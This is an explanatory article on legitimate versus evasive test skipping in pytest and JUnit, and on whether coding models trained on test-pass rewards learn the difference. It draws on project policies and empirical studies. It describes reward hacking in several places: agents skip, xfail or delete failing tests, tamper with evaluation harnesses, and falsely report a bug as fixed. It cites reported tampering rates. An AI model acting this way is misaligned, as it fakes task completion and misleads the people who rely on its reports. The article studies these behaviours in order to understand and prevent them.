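# Legitimate and evasive test skipping, and whether coding models learn the difference

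## What is a skipped test, and why can skipping one earn a reward?

Test skipping means switching off an automated software test while leaving it in the code. Developers do this routinely, for example when the test needs Windows and the machine runs Linux, when it covers a feature that nobody has written yet, or when a database is unavailable. The same one-line edit can also make a failure go away without fixing the fault. A legitimate skip is, roughly, one with a good reason behind it. An evasive skip serves to hide a failure that its author was supposed to fix or report.

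The difference matters for AI safety because language models now write and repair a lot of code, and the companies that build them often train them on a score computed automatically from test results. The models have learned from human code that contains many skips, and some have later skipped tests to get a passing result. No published study seems to have directly tested whether such models have learned when a skip is justified or only that a skip removes a failure, so most of the evidence comes from related questions.

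### Tests, assertions and continuous integration

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and checks the result. The check is an assertion, a statement that must hold if the program is correct. For example, a function might return the number of days in February for a given year. One test calls it with 2024 and asserts that the answer is 29. Another calls it with 1900 and asserts that the answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the programmer forgot the century rule, the 2024 test will pass and the 1900 test will fail.

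In *unittest*, the documentation for Python's built-in testing tool, Purcell, Drake and Hettinger define a test suite as a collection of tests and a test runner as the component that runs them and reports the outcome. The runner can report the outcome as text for a person or as a bare value for another program. The value matters more here because a good deal of software acts on it without a person looking.

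Continuous integration is the main example. The essay *Continuous Integration* (2024), on Martin Fowler's website, describes it as a practice in which every member of a team merges changes into the shared code at least daily, and an automated build, including tests, verifies each merge. Teams can make this verification compulsory. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a proposed change to a protected branch cannot merge until the required checks pass, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. A single failing test can therefore block an unrelated change.

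### Ways to switch a test off

Two frameworks serve as examples here: pytest, for the language Python, and JUnit, for Java. In pytest, a developer who wants to put the century test aside adds one line above it:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="century rule not implemented yet")
def test_century_year():
    assert days_in_february(1900) == 28
```

The JUnit version looks much the same:

```java
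@Disabled("century rule not implemented yet")
@Test
void centuryYear() {
    assertEquals(28, daysInFebruary(1900));
}
```

The words in quotation marks are the stated reason. Both frameworks accept any text there and don't check it. A developer can also leave the reason out, although JUnit's *Disabling Tests* notes that the JUnit team recommends a short explanation and that some development teams require a bug tracker number. Older Java code uses `@Ignore` instead of `@Disabled`, and the reason was optional in that version of JUnit too.

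This is an unconditional skip: the test stays off everywhere until somebody removes the line. The frameworks offer several other forms.

| Form | pytest | JUnit |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional skip | `@pytest.mark.skip(reason="...")` | `@Disabled("...")` |
| Conditional skip | `@pytest.mark.skipif(sys.platform == "win32", reason="...")` | `@DisabledOnOs(WINDOWS)` |
| Skip raised while the test runs | `pytest.skip("...")` | `assumeTrue(databaseIsUp())` |
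| Expected failure, ordinary | `@pytest.mark.xfail(reason="...")` | no built-in form; developers traditionally use `@Disabled` |
| Expected failure, strict | `@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True)` | `@ExpectedToFail`, from the add-on library JUnit Pioneer |

A conditional skip applies only when a checkable condition holds. JUnit's *Conditional Test Execution* lists conditions on the operating system, processor architecture, Java version and environment variables. Developers can also write their own, such as one that skips a graphical test on a machine without a display. Because the test still runs on every other machine, a conditional skip is more informative than an unconditional one, provided that the condition is not always true. The syntax doesn't prevent a developer from writing one that is.

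Sometimes a developer can't know whether a test should continue until it is running, so they put the skip inside the test. JUnit's *Assumptions* explains that in Java, a call such as `assumeTrue` does nothing if its condition holds. Otherwise, it throws a special exception that aborts the test without marking it as a failure.

Unlike a skipped test, a test marked as an expected failure normally does run. The developer marks it because they expect it to fail, typically because of a known bug, and the runner reports the failure under a separate heading. If the test passes unexpectedly, pytest still counts the suite as successful by default but fails it under the strict setting, according to *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests*. Python's own `unittest` always fails the suite in this case.

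The strict form exists to catch markers left in place after the bug is fixed. Marcono1234 (2022), in *Add ExpectedToFail test extension*, the contribution that brought the feature to JUnit Pioneer, explains that a test marked `@Disabled` can stay off long after the fault is fixed because nothing draws attention to it. But strictness gives no protection while the fault remains. As long as the century rule is missing, the century test fails as expected and the suite passes. In pytest, setting `run=False` on the marker records an expected failure without running the test, and calling `pytest.xfail()` partway through a test stops it there, so later assertions never run.

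A developer can also delete a test or turn it into a comment, which the language ignores. Neither counts as a skip here, because a skipped test stays in the code as a test, but the effect on a score can be the same. A skipped test normally appears in the runner's report, while a deleted one appears only in the project's edit history. The pytest source code also defines command-line options, `--ignore` and `--deselect`, that leave tests out of a run without changing the test files.

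### What the runner reports

At the end of a run, pytest prints separate counts of tests that passed, failed, were skipped, failed as expected or passed unexpectedly. To keep the output short, it omits the details of skips and expected failures, including the reasons for them, unless the developer uses the `-r` option.

The runner also returns an exit code, a number that other programs read. pytest's *Exit codes* lists 0 for a run in which all tests passed, 1 for a run in which some failed, and 5 for a run that collected no tests. The pytest source code applies a looser rule for 0. It counts failures, excluding expected ones, and returns 1 only if the count is above zero. Skips aren't counted, so a suite with a skip marker on every test returns 0, but if somebody deletes all the tests, it returns 5.

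Python's built-in tool behaves similarly. Purcell and colleagues show a sample run in which the runner skips all four tests and the final result is `OK (skipped=4)`.

Tools further along the chain mostly do the same. When a Java test aborts on a failed assumption, according to HowToDoInJava's *JUnit 5 Assumptions*, the build tool Maven counts it as skipped and the build succeeds. GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success", and a job is a larger unit of automated work that may contain an entire test suite. A skipped test can also go uncounted. Maven Surefire's *Skipped tests (by annotation @EnabledIfEnvironmentVariable on the test class) are not reported*, a bug report on Maven's test-running component, describes an upgrade after which the summary for a skipped test class changed from one test run and one skipped to zero for both.

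The convention is sensible. If a Windows-only test counted as a failure on Linux, the suite could never pass there, and developers would soon stop noticing new failures among the permanent ones. In *Skipped tests should not mark build as UNSTABLE*, Weiss addressed the maintainers of Jenkins, a continuous integration server that at the time downgraded some builds with skipped tests. He argued that skips carry no information about whether a build is stable, and that a developer who wants a warning should let the test fail. The maintainers closed the issue as fixed. His argument depends on the assumption that whoever writes the skip has nothing to gain from a passing result.

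### How a coding model is made

Coding models are large language models that developers build in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, a training program shows the model an enormous body of text, including public source code, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). If skip markers often follow certain comments or imports, the model becomes able to produce them in such places. The training objective depends only on how well the model predicts the text, so whether a developer's stated reason for skipping a test was true doesn't matter, except where the surrounding text reveals it.

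The next stage, fine-tuning, continues the training in a similar way on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score on each attempt guides the training. For code, the score is usually a verifiable reward, one that a program computes, mostly from whether tests pass. A typical task consists of a project with a fault, an instruction to repair the fault and a test suite. In one complete attempt, called a rollout, the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops. The scoring program then runs the tests and converts the outcome into a number, often 1 or 0.

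The model as it stands when this stage begins is the initial policy, "policy" being the field's word for whatever determines which action comes next. Training changes the policy so as to raise the average reward. In one common method the model produces several rollouts of the same task, and each rollout *i* receives an advantage equal to its own reward minus the average of the group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

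The update raises the probability of actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions in rollouts with a negative advantage. The reward alone determines the size and direction of the change. If the reward measures the task badly, the model can earn it without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called reward hacking.

### Ten tests and two scoring rules

Suppose the calendar function has ten tests. Nine pass, and the century test fails because the function is missing the century rule. The model is instructed to make the function correct. A designer might score the result in either of two ways. The no-failure rule gives a reward of 1 if the runner reports no failed test. The named-tests rule lists the ten tests by name and gives a reward of 1 only if all of them passed.

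| What the model does | Runner's report | No-failure rule | Named-tests rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 passed, 1 failed | 0 | 0 |
| Adds the century rule | 10 passed | 1 | 1 |
| Skips the century test | 9 passed, 1 skipped | 1 | 0 |
| Marks it as an expected failure | 9 passed, 1 failed as expected | 1 | 0 |
| Deletes it | 9 passed | 1 | 0 |
| Skips all ten tests | 10 skipped | 1 | 0 |

Under the no-failure rule, adding one line to skip a failing test earns the same reward as fixing the code. Partial credit doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If the score is the number of tests passed divided by the number that ran, skipping the one failing test out of ten raises the score from 9/10 to 9/9.

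The effect on training follows from the formula above. Say that the model produces eight rollouts, of which one adds the century rule, one skips the test and six leave the failure in place. Under the no-failure rule two rollouts earn 1, the average is 0.25, and the repair and the skip both receive an advantage of +0.75. The update encourages them equally. Under the named-tests rule only the repair earns 1. The average falls to 0.125, the repair receives +0.875, and the skip receives −0.125, the same as the rollouts that achieved nothing. (The skip has to turn up in some rollout before either rule can act on it; where it comes from is a separate matter.)

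The named-tests rule doesn't prevent all gaming. A model could rewrite the century test to expect 29, and all ten named tests would pass unless the scorer first restored the original test files. Also, neither the named-tests rule nor the no-failure rule accounts for why a test is skipped. If the tenth test really did need Windows and the scorer ran on Linux, skipping it would be the right edit, but the named-tests rule would give no reward for it. The no-failure rule would reward it exactly as it rewards the evasive skip.

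The line of code doesn't show whether a skip is legitimate. A team that has put off the century rule until its next release may write `@pytest.mark.skip(reason="century rule not implemented yet")`, and so may a model whose task was to implement that rule. The edit is the same and the stated reason is true in both cases, so it is unclear what the model learned from seeing it.

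## What makes a skip legitimate or evasive?

Since the same line of code can be sound engineering or a way to hide a failure, the difference has to lie in the facts around it. Six criteria seem plausible:

- the skip has a stated reason;
- the reason is true;
- the reason is still current;
- the author had the authority to skip the test;
- the people who rely on the tests can see the skip and follow it up;
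- the skip doesn't remove a failure that the author's task was to fix.

Each criterion catches some bad skips, but none is enough alone.

### One marker in five situations

Suppose that a program exports reports to a file, and its developers run the tests on both Linux and Windows. One test has this conditional skip:

```python
@pytest.mark.skipif(sys.platform == "win32",
                    reason="fails on Windows, see issue 412")
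def test_export_report():
    ...
```

The test runs on Linux but is skipped on Windows. "Issue 412" is an entry in the project's issue tracker, where developers record bugs and requests. The marker fits at least five situations.

| Situation | What lies behind the marker | Kind of skip |
|---|---|---|
| Platform limit | The export needs a Unix feature that Windows lacks. Issue 412 records this, and the project doesn't offer the export on Windows. | Legitimate |
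| Assigned bug | The export mishandles Windows file paths. The author's task was to fix issue 412, and the author presents the task as done. | Evasive |
| Closed issue | A developer fixed issue 412 two years ago, and the test would now pass on Windows. | Stale |
| Invented issue | The test fails on Windows for an unknown cause. The author made up the number instead of reporting the failure. | Evasive |
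| Owner's request | The export has the same path bug, but the project owner asked the author to turn the test off on Windows until the next release. | Legitimate |

### Where each criterion falls short

All five skips have a stated reason, so having one doesn't distinguish legitimate skips from evasive ones. Some legitimate skips don't need a stated reason because the condition makes it obvious, as when a test that reads the Windows registry is skipped on Linux. A stated reason is still useful because it gives a reviewer a claim to check.

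Checking the claim exposes the invented issue but not the assigned bug, because the test does fail on Windows and issue 412 does describe the failure. "Fails on Windows" names only a symptom, and it is also true of tests that somebody ought to repair. In a 2011 discussion among Python contributors, Ezio Melotti proposed skip messages that also give the cause. For example, he would add to the message "No module named 'winreg'" that winreg is available only on Windows. A reader can then see that nobody could make the test pass on a machine that doesn't run Windows.

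A reason therefore has to be sufficient as well as true, and developers disagree about what is sufficient. Moore (2010), in *configuring the buildbot to skip some tests?*, wanted a way to mark a test temporarily as a known issue on one of Python's build machines, so that a single bug wouldn't make the machine useless. Löwis (2010), replying in the thread, questioned the point of automated testing if people work around serious problems, such as an interpreter crash, instead of fixing them. He allowed that an unfixable bug in someone else's software might be different. Moore had already partly conceded the point, acknowledging that a similar failure on his own machine had pushed him into fixing the bug.

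A reason for skipping a test can also lapse. Issue 412 may have been a good reason until the fix arrived, but after that the skip marker only kept a working test switched off. Age alone doesn't show that a reason has lapsed, since a platform limit can be ten years old and still hold. A reason is valid if it is true, current and sufficient. A skip is stale if its reason was once valid but has lapsed.

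A developer can have a valid reason to skip a test but lack the authority to do so. A contributor who comes across the path bug while working on something else may be right that the test should be off for now, but the decision belongs to the team that owns the test. Authority alone doesn't make a skip legitimate. If a project owner orders a skip to make a release look healthier than it is, the developer who complies is following instructions, but the skip still misleads everyone who relies on the result.

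How visible a skip is depends partly on how the test is skipped. Chromium's *On disabling tests*, from the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, describes a test that needs a graphics processor, finds none and exits early with "success". The reason for skipping is valid, but the runner counts a pass, so its report doesn't show the skip. If developers exclude the test at compile time, only someone who reads the source code can find out that it exists. A skip marker that the test framework recognizes is easier to trace, because the runner can list the disabled tests.

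Disclosure can change how a skip should be judged when the test covers the bug the model was assigned to fix. Suppose a model fails to fix the path bug, skips the test and tells the owner that the bug remains. The task isn't done, but the owner knows this and can reject the skip. If the model instead writes that the export now works on Windows, the skip is evasive.

The last criterion, whether the skip removes the failure that the author had to fix, is the only one of the six that cleanly separates the assigned bug from the owner's request, since the code, bug and marker text are the same in both cases. But it misses the invented issue if the test had nothing to do with the author's task. It can also wrongly count a reasonable skip as evasive, for example when a developer sets out to fix a failure, finds that an outside library causes it and gets the owner's agreement to skip the test.

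By these criteria, a skip is legitimate if it has a valid reason, lies within the author's authority and is visible to those who rely on the tests. A skip is evasive if it functions to hide a failure, so a model's edit can be judged without working out the model's motives. Some skips are neither legitimate nor evasive. For example, an honest author may leave a skip in place after the reason for it has gone, or carelessly skip the wrong test.

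A reviewer who sees only the edit can't tell the five situations apart. The reviewer could identify the closed issue by running the test on Windows, and the invented one by opening the tracker. To tell the assigned bug from the owner's request, the reviewer also has to know what instructions the author was given, which may not appear in the code or the tracker.

### What frameworks and linters check

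The pytest documentation distinguishes skips, for tests that can pass only under certain conditions, from expected failures, for missing features and unfixed bugs. By this standard, the test affected by the platform limit should be skipped, and the one affected by the path bug should be marked as an expected failure, regardless of who was supposed to fix the bug.

The choice between skip and xfail affects how easily a reason can go stale. *How and why I use pytest's xfail* (2021) reports that many people confuse the two markers, and argues that an expected failure can reveal when an unrelated change fixes a known bug. The test is also an acceptance criterion, since a proper fix has to make it pass. In the closed-issue case, a strict xfail would have exposed the stale marker two years ago.

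Linters inspect code without running it, so they can check only what is written there. Rule RSPEC-1607 in SonarSource's *Java static code analysis* flags any ignored JUnit test that has no comment explaining why it is off. SonarSource is concerned that a test ignored temporarily, perhaps because of an infrastructure problem, may never be turned back on. The rule also flags `assumeTrue(false)`, which looks like a runtime condition but always skips the test.

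The rule can be used to detect a missing explanation, but not to check whether the explanation is good or whether the ticket it cites exists. "See Ticket #1234" satisfies the rule, and so would "fails on Windows, see issue 412" on a disabled Java test in any of the five situations. A model that always supplies a plausible sentence would therefore never break the rule.

### How large projects decide

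Chromium has stricter rules for its web tests, which compare how the browser renders a page with a stored result called a baseline. If the output changes, Chromium's *Web Test Expectations and Baselines* tells developers to store the new output as the baseline wherever possible, even if it contains an error. This keeps the rest of the test useful while they work on the bug. Where a new baseline isn't possible, they can withdraw the change that caused the failure, which Chromium strongly prefers, or add a line to a file of expected failures.

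Each line in that file should have a bug identifier, and a linter flags any line without one. The linter also accepts a username in place of a bug number, so the rule makes someone answerable without requiring a written reason. Tests that can never pass on a platform go in a separate file, `NeverFixTests`. The platform limit would belong there, and the owner's request would become an expected failure with a bug number.

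According to the header of its main expectations file, Chromium doesn't allow lines there that only skip a test. Developers normally record a failing or flaky test (one that passes on some runs and fails on others) with an expectation, so that it still runs and produces data. The few exceptions include slow tests that time out and, rarely, tests that harm the test runner or other tests. Chromium has a separate file for expectations whose bugs have had no activity for three months. Developers may move only certain kinds of entry there, mainly platform-specific ones and imported tests, and should delete the tests behind other stale lines. Bug inactivity is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that the reason for an entry no longer applies.

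Chromium disables other tests more readily. *Handling a failing test* tells developers to file a bug that includes part of the log, the action taken and preferably an owner, and then to disable the test only on the affected platforms. The sample comment, "Crashes on Mac/Win only" with a link to a bug, closely resembles the marker for issue 412. Chromium once had prefixes that kept such tests running while ignoring failures, but dropped them because they slowed the build machines and caused false failures for developers. So good practice within one project can mean either running a broken test or disabling it, depending on the problems that running it causes.

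Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pays more attention to who decides to disable a test. Its *Sheriffing/Test Disabling Policy*, an old page that gives Android 2.3 as an example of a new platform, covers tests that fail intermittently. Developers first file a bug, involve the test's author and expect a response within two business days. If none comes, they ask the owner of that part of the code and wait two more days before disabling the test. If a test fails at least 30% of the time, they file a bug and disable the test without waiting for a response. If the test is new or changed in the past week, they will most likely withdraw the patch that contained it. The code's owner must sign off if most of the tests for a feature are disabled.

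Another page, Mozilla's *Auto-tools/Projects/Stockwell/disable-recommended*, calls for a bug to be reviewed when it reaches 150 failures in 21 days. Reviewers consider waiting if a fix is close. Otherwise they add a skip condition, another developer reviews it, and the bug stays open. In one example, a test is already disabled on Windows because of a timeout. It then fails on more platforms until only 32-bit Linux is left, and the page recommends replacing the condition with `true`, which disables the test everywhere, on the grounds that a test running on a single platform has little value unless it is specific to that platform. This skip deliberately covers more than the recorded failures, so an outside reviewer could easily take it for evasion.

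Skipping many tests can also be part of the assigned task. When developers begin testing on a new configuration, such as a new version of Windows, Mozilla's *Turning on Firefox tests for a new configuration (manual)* tells them to annotate every failure that isn't intermittent, often with a skip condition. A model assigned that task could correctly add dozens of skips to failing tests, but the same edits would be evasive if its task were to make Firefox work on the new version.

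The test suite for CPython, the main implementation of Python, flags some skips as possible faults. It reports an "unexpected skip" when a whole test file doesn't run on a platform where it should. According to Python's *Running and writing tests*, this often happens because an optional component failed to build without a dependency. Löwis, quoted by Janssen (2010) in *OS X buildbots*, described a stricter original purpose. Tim Peters, who added the feature, wanted to know whether his Windows build included every optional package that could work there, so only tests that "absolutely cannot work on the platform" were supposed to skip. On this view, a missing library isn't a valid reason to skip a test, because the developer should have installed it.

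In a 2011 discussion, contributors to Python argued against counting unexpected skips as failures. Coghlan (2013) pointed out that doing so wouldn't be enough. CPython tests had repeatedly stopped running without anyone noticing, sometimes because of an incorrect skip condition, and a check on whole files misses a problem with a single test. An incorrect condition leaves the same gap in testing as an evasive skip, even though nobody lied or tried to avoid work.

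### Rules for models

These projects wrote their rules for people who have colleagues, a reputation and access to the tracker. Developers of coding models face a related problem when they decide which behaviour to penalise in training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists seven "hacking-susceptible" behaviours that might let a coding agent, a model that runs commands and edits files, pass the tests without doing the intended debugging.

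Skips fall under two of the seven behaviours. Adding a skip or an expected failure counts as test-oracle tampering, which means changing whatever determines the correct result, including tests, assertions and stored outputs. Changing which tests run counts as evaluation-harness tampering, which also covers edits to configuration files, timeouts and retries. The other five behaviours are retrieving a ready-made solution, looking up a fix online, searching the project's history for one, fitting the code to visible tests, and choosing a patch based on how the grader is likely to work.

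An automated review of rollouts by one of the team's models, Qwen-Turbo, found test-oracle tampering in 3.69% of them and evaluation-harness tampering in 8.25%. Rollouts with oracle tampering passed the scoring tests 47.29% of the time and those with harness tampering 41.47%, compared with 59.99% for all rollouts. The team suggests that its hardened environments had reduced the reward for such shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that agents change tests mainly when a task is already going badly. The tampering rates don't measure how often agents skip tests evasively, because they don't separate skips from other edits or justified skips from unjustified ones.

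The paper's example of harness tampering shows how hard that separation would be. An agent working on the browser qutebrowser planned a marker that would skip certain tests on versions of Qt, the toolkit the browser is built on, where a necessary feature doesn't work. This looks like the platform limit from the earlier example. The Qwen Team notes that harness changes "must be distinguished from legitimate compatibility gating", meaning conditions that turn a test off where the software can't support it, but the table gives no procedure for doing so.

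The example of oracle tampering leaves it just as unclear whether the agent was allowed to change the tests. The instructions said the agent did not have to ("DON'T have to") modify the testing logic or any tests, and it created a separate test file to reproduce the bug. The Qwen Team calls the instruction a constraint, although the quoted words could also mean that changing the tests was merely unnecessary. The table's categories are also broad enough to cover accepted practice elsewhere. It lists updating stored outputs as evidence of oracle tampering, but Chromium tells developers to update them.

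The list is most useful for choosing which rollouts to inspect. The Qwen Team built a monitor that penalises high-risk patterns during reinforcement learning. The patterns the team describes mostly involve access to information, such as searching for the original fix. A command log can reveal these patterns without anyone judging whether a skip was justified.

### Strict rules and judgment

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, discusses the choice between rules and judgment in general terms. Clear rules make violations easier to identify and don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them, but they can produce bad outcomes in situations that nobody anticipated. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, but sees a stronger case for firm rules where errors would have severe consequences or judgment may not be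 robust enough. It warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match what the document describes.

A ban on all skips is easy to enforce, because a program can search the edit for skip markers and reject it without running anything on Windows or opening the tracker. But the ban would reject both legitimate skips in the issue 412 example. It could also push authors towards methods that are harder to detect, such as the early exit that counts as a success. Anthropic also warns that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where it doesn't help the user may have broad effects on the model's character. A model that learned to refuse a skip the owner had asked for might also learn to put a clean record ahead of the owner's needs, though nobody appears to have tested this.

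A rule that considers reasons needs a reviewer, who will make mistakes. Let *p* be the share of skips that are evasive, and assume for simplicity that the rest are legitimate. Let *a* be the share of legitimate skips that the rule rejects and *b* the share of evasive skips that it accepts. If these errors cost *L* and *E* respectively, the average cost per skip is

(1 − p) · a · L + p · b · E

Suppose one skip in ten is evasive, and a reviewer rejects 5% of legitimate skips and accepts 20% of evasive ones. A rule that only requires a stated reason accepts every skip if authors always write one. With *L* set to 1, the losses are as follows.

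| Rule | Cost if E = 1 | Cost if E = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban every skip | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Require a stated reason | 0.1 | 10 |
| Have a reviewer check the reason | 0.065 | 2.045 |

The reviewer does best when accepting an evasive skip is as harmful as rejecting a legitimate one, with the simple text rule close behind. The ban does better than the reviewer once accepting an evasive skip is about 43 times as harmful. That ratio might be reasonable for medical device software but absurd for a hobby project. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's time, which would favour the ban further.

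It also treats *p* and *b* as fixed, but they may change if the rule determines a training reward. A reviewer who accepts one evasive skip in five would then also be rewarding that skip. If the accepted evasive skips share a feature, such as a specific issue number or a confident explanation, training can make that feature more common. Both the share of skips that are evasive and the share of evasive skips that are accepted may then rise. A reviewer who looks up the issue and runs the test on Windows is harder to fool this way than one who only reads the stated reason.

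## Why do developers skip tests, and do they say why?

If developers usually have a good reason for skipping a test, a researcher should usually be able to find it in the project's history. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, looked for these reasons in 15 large open-source Java projects, including the data-processing systems Hadoop and Flink. They found a reason for about nine in ten of the disabled tests they examined, but they searched well beyond the test files to do so, and many of the reasons no longer applied.

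### Finding the disabled tests

The researchers' program went through about 122,000 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from January 2015 to January 2020. Language models wrote very little code in those years, so the results describe what human developers did.

The program counted four edits as disabling a test: adding `@Ignore`, switching the test off through a setting in TestNG (another Java test framework), deleting the `@Test` annotation that marks a method as a test, and commenting out the whole test. The last two aren't skips in the sense used so far.

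A Java method without `@Test` may be a helper that was never a test, so the program counted it only if the same method was an active test in an earlier or later version. To find commented-out tests, the program looked for `@Test` inside a comment, followed by a valid method signature and a matching closing bracket. It then compared successive versions of the code using a tool that recognises renamed and moved code, so that a renamed test wouldn't look like a deletion. The researchers checked 584 of the detected changes by hand and found that 97% were correct. They couldn't measure how many commented-out tests the program had missed.

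In all, it found 3,111 disabling changes in 949 commits, less than 1% of all commits. These commits disabled more than three tests each on average, so a single decision may account for several tests in the figures below.

### The reasons in the Java projects

Kim and colleagues sampled 349 disabled tests, including at least one from each project. Two of the researchers independently read the commit message, the test code, the comments around it and any bug report. If that wasn't enough, they looked at other commits to the same files. Each drafted a set of categories, and the two merged their lists and discussed every disagreement.

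Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.7. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement were 30%, for example, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that they agreed on 79% of cases. That is good enough for the broad picture, though some tests near the border between two categories could have gone either way.

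| Reason for disabling the test | Tests | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding test failures | 133 | 81 during work on a bug fix, 42 flaky, 7 with bugs that developers had decided not to fix, 2 slow, 1 library incompatibility |
| Precautions during feature work | 78 | 62 for new or improved features, 12 for features on their way out, 4 during refactoring |
| Manual testing | 38 | 24 that need manual setup, such as a secret key, 13 expensive to run, 1 experimental |
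| Dependency problems | 21 | 17 with dependencies that are hard to maintain, 4 waiting for a dependency to add something |
| Test design | 16 | 14 unwanted tests inherited from another class, 2 redundant |
| Other | 41 | 32 unknown, 5 obsolete, 4 disabled by mistake |

The rows add up to 327, but the paper's text gives a total of 338 in one place and 131 instead of 133 for the first group. The researchers excluded nine false detections, which explains part of the gap from 349. The differences are too small to change the overall findings.

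For the 32 unknown cases, about 10% of the 327, the coders found no discussion or comment that explained the change. Sometimes there was only a commit message such as "Disable Test". A developer may still have had a good reason and told a colleague without writing it down.

The reasons the coders recovered weren't necessarily valid. The coders wanted to know why a developer had disabled a test and didn't set out to judge whether the explanation was true or sufficient, so a false but plausible explanation would probably have ended up in one of the ordinary categories.

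### Hiding a failure and evading it

The largest category, 40% of the disabled tests, contains tests that had been failing when developers switched them off. That doesn't necessarily make the skips evasive. In 81 of the 133 cases, developers were working on a fix at the time. Kim and colleagues noticed that developers made some effort to keep track of these tests, for example by filing a bug report as a reminder to turn the test back on. The legitimacy of such a skip depends partly on what the developer later reported about the bug, which the category doesn't show.

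The 42 flaky tests are harder to judge. A test that fails at random can hold up unrelated work, so Mozilla lets developers disable such tests after following a set procedure. But the random failures may come from a real fault in the program. Developers later re-enabled only seven of the 42 tests.

The seven tests with bugs that nobody meant to fix look most like evasion. The researchers found no mention of them in the documentation or in Jira, the issue tracker, and none came back into use during the study period. But the records don't show whether the developer had the team's agreement or had been asked to fix the bug.

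The "hiding" label has little to do with honesty, as two examples from outside that category show. In Flink, developers commented out tests for retrieving log files and left a TODO to activate them once the new web interface supported it. In Hadoop, developers disabled a test with the comment "requires HDDS-801", the issue number for a feature that wasn't in place yet. The coders classed both as precautions during feature work. Both tests would presumably have failed if run, so they differ from the 81 bug-fix cases mainly because the developers were building something instead of repairing it.

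Python developers do the same. *Unit Testing, Model Validation, and Biological Simulation* (2015) describes the practice at OpenWorm, a project that simulates a nematode worm. Its developers often write tests for scientific data before adding the data to the database, and skip those tests until the data is added. Otherwise the continuous integration system would reject their contributions because of tests that couldn't pass yet. The paper gives no figures, but it describes these skips as a normal part of writing tests first.

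The table isn't enough to calculate a rate of evasive skipping, whether one counts all 133 hidden failures or only the seven abandoned ones, because that would require knowing what each developer had been asked to do. The researchers also looked only at changes that had reached a project's main branch, so the data excludes evasive skips that reviewers spotted and rejected.

### Where developers write the reason

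The people who classified the reasons could consult the project's whole history, and the paper doesn't report how many of the reasons were in the test file itself. The Flink and Hadoop explanations were right beside the tests, but others may have been only in a commit message or a bug report. Someone with just the test file would therefore probably find fewer than nine reasons in ten.

The evidence on this is better for conditional skips in Python, where the marker has a place for the reason. Job and Hora (2024), in *How and Why Developers Implement OS-Specific Tests*, searched 100 popular Python projects for tests that check the operating system. They found 703 such checks in markers above tests, of which 637 used pytest's `skipif`. They read all 703 messages, set aside 277 (39%) as generic or unclear, and sorted the other 426 by the reason given.

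| Stated reason | Share of the 426 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External resource unavailable | 29.6% | "No py-spy on Windows" |
| Standard library feature unsupported | 18.1% | "Windows does not support forking" |
| Flaky test | 13.8% | "Flaky on Mac. Issue #27562" |
| Different file path conventions | 11.7% | "Windows does not support double dotted directories" |
| Particular continuous integration machine required | 10.6% | "only run on Linux CI machines" |
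| File operation unsupported | 6.3% | "Windows doesn't support moving open files" |

The remaining tenth had less common reasons, such as slow performance.

About six in ten of these markers had a clear explanation where they appeared, and some of the others may not have needed one. *PSASpotter* (2026), which presents a tool for finding functions that work only on certain platforms, treats skip markers on tests that use those functions as defensive programming.

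*An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects* (2026) goes further and counts a conditional skip as a repair. Its examples of how developers fix portability problems include a `skipif` that turns tests off on macOS. The marker makes the test suite usable on macOS, but it doesn't make the program work there. Whether it counts as a fix depends on what macOS support the project promised.

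Developers also skip flaky tests under conditions that look like platform limits, such as running on macOS. In 59 of the 426 cases, the stated problem was that the test failed at random. Job and Hora consider skipping these tests bad practice because the feature then goes untested on that system. Only six of the 703 markers were expected failures, which pytest recommends for unfixed bugs.

Some skips have no marker. Job and Hora also looked at operating system checks inside the code of tests and their helper functions, and found 62 that skipped the test. In one, from the video downloader youtube-dl, the test returns early, which the runner counts as a pass.

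The Java study missed most skips for unsupported platforms because its detection rules didn't include `@Disabled`, `@DisabledOnOs` or a failed `assumeTrue`. Its table of reasons therefore has no row for unsupported platforms, but this doesn't mean that Java developers rarely skip tests for that reason. The study may have left out many of the skips that are easiest to justify.

Even a complete edit history wouldn't show how often a test was skipped if the skip is decided at run time. It would contain the line `assumeTrue(databaseIsUp())` but no record of when the database was down. If somebody misconfigured the test machine, the test might never run, and only the logs would show it.

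The Java and Python figures can't be combined, because the researchers studying Java looked for a reason in a project's full records, while those studying Python judged a single message. The Python sample also includes only markers that check the operating system, so it leaves out plain `@pytest.mark.skip` markers and most skips for a missing library.

### How long the reasons last

Kim and colleagues followed 3,017 disabled tests. By the end of the study period, developers had re-enabled 918 (30%) and deleted 848 (28%). The other 1,251 (41%) were still disabled.

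Developers may have turned some of those 1,251 tests back on after January 2020, and they had little time to do so before then for tests disabled in the final month. But most of the tests had already been off for far longer than a normal repair would take. They had been off for a median of about 793 days, compared with 39 days for tests that developers turned back on and 92 days for tests they deleted.

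How often developers re-enabled a skipped test varied somewhat with the reason for the skip. They re-enabled 30 of the 62 tests disabled during work on new or improved features, five of the 17 affected by a troublesome dependency, and seven of the 32 with no known reason. In 582 of the 1,011 changes that re-enabled tests, developers left the test itself unchanged.

The most direct evidence of stale skips comes from the 141 tests in the manual sample that were still disabled. Developers had already fixed the issue behind 68% of them. Another 22% had no record in Jira, and only 10% related to an unresolved issue. In Hive, a data warehouse system, several tests were still disabled after their bug reports, including HIVE-18341, had been closed, apparently because developers forgot about them.

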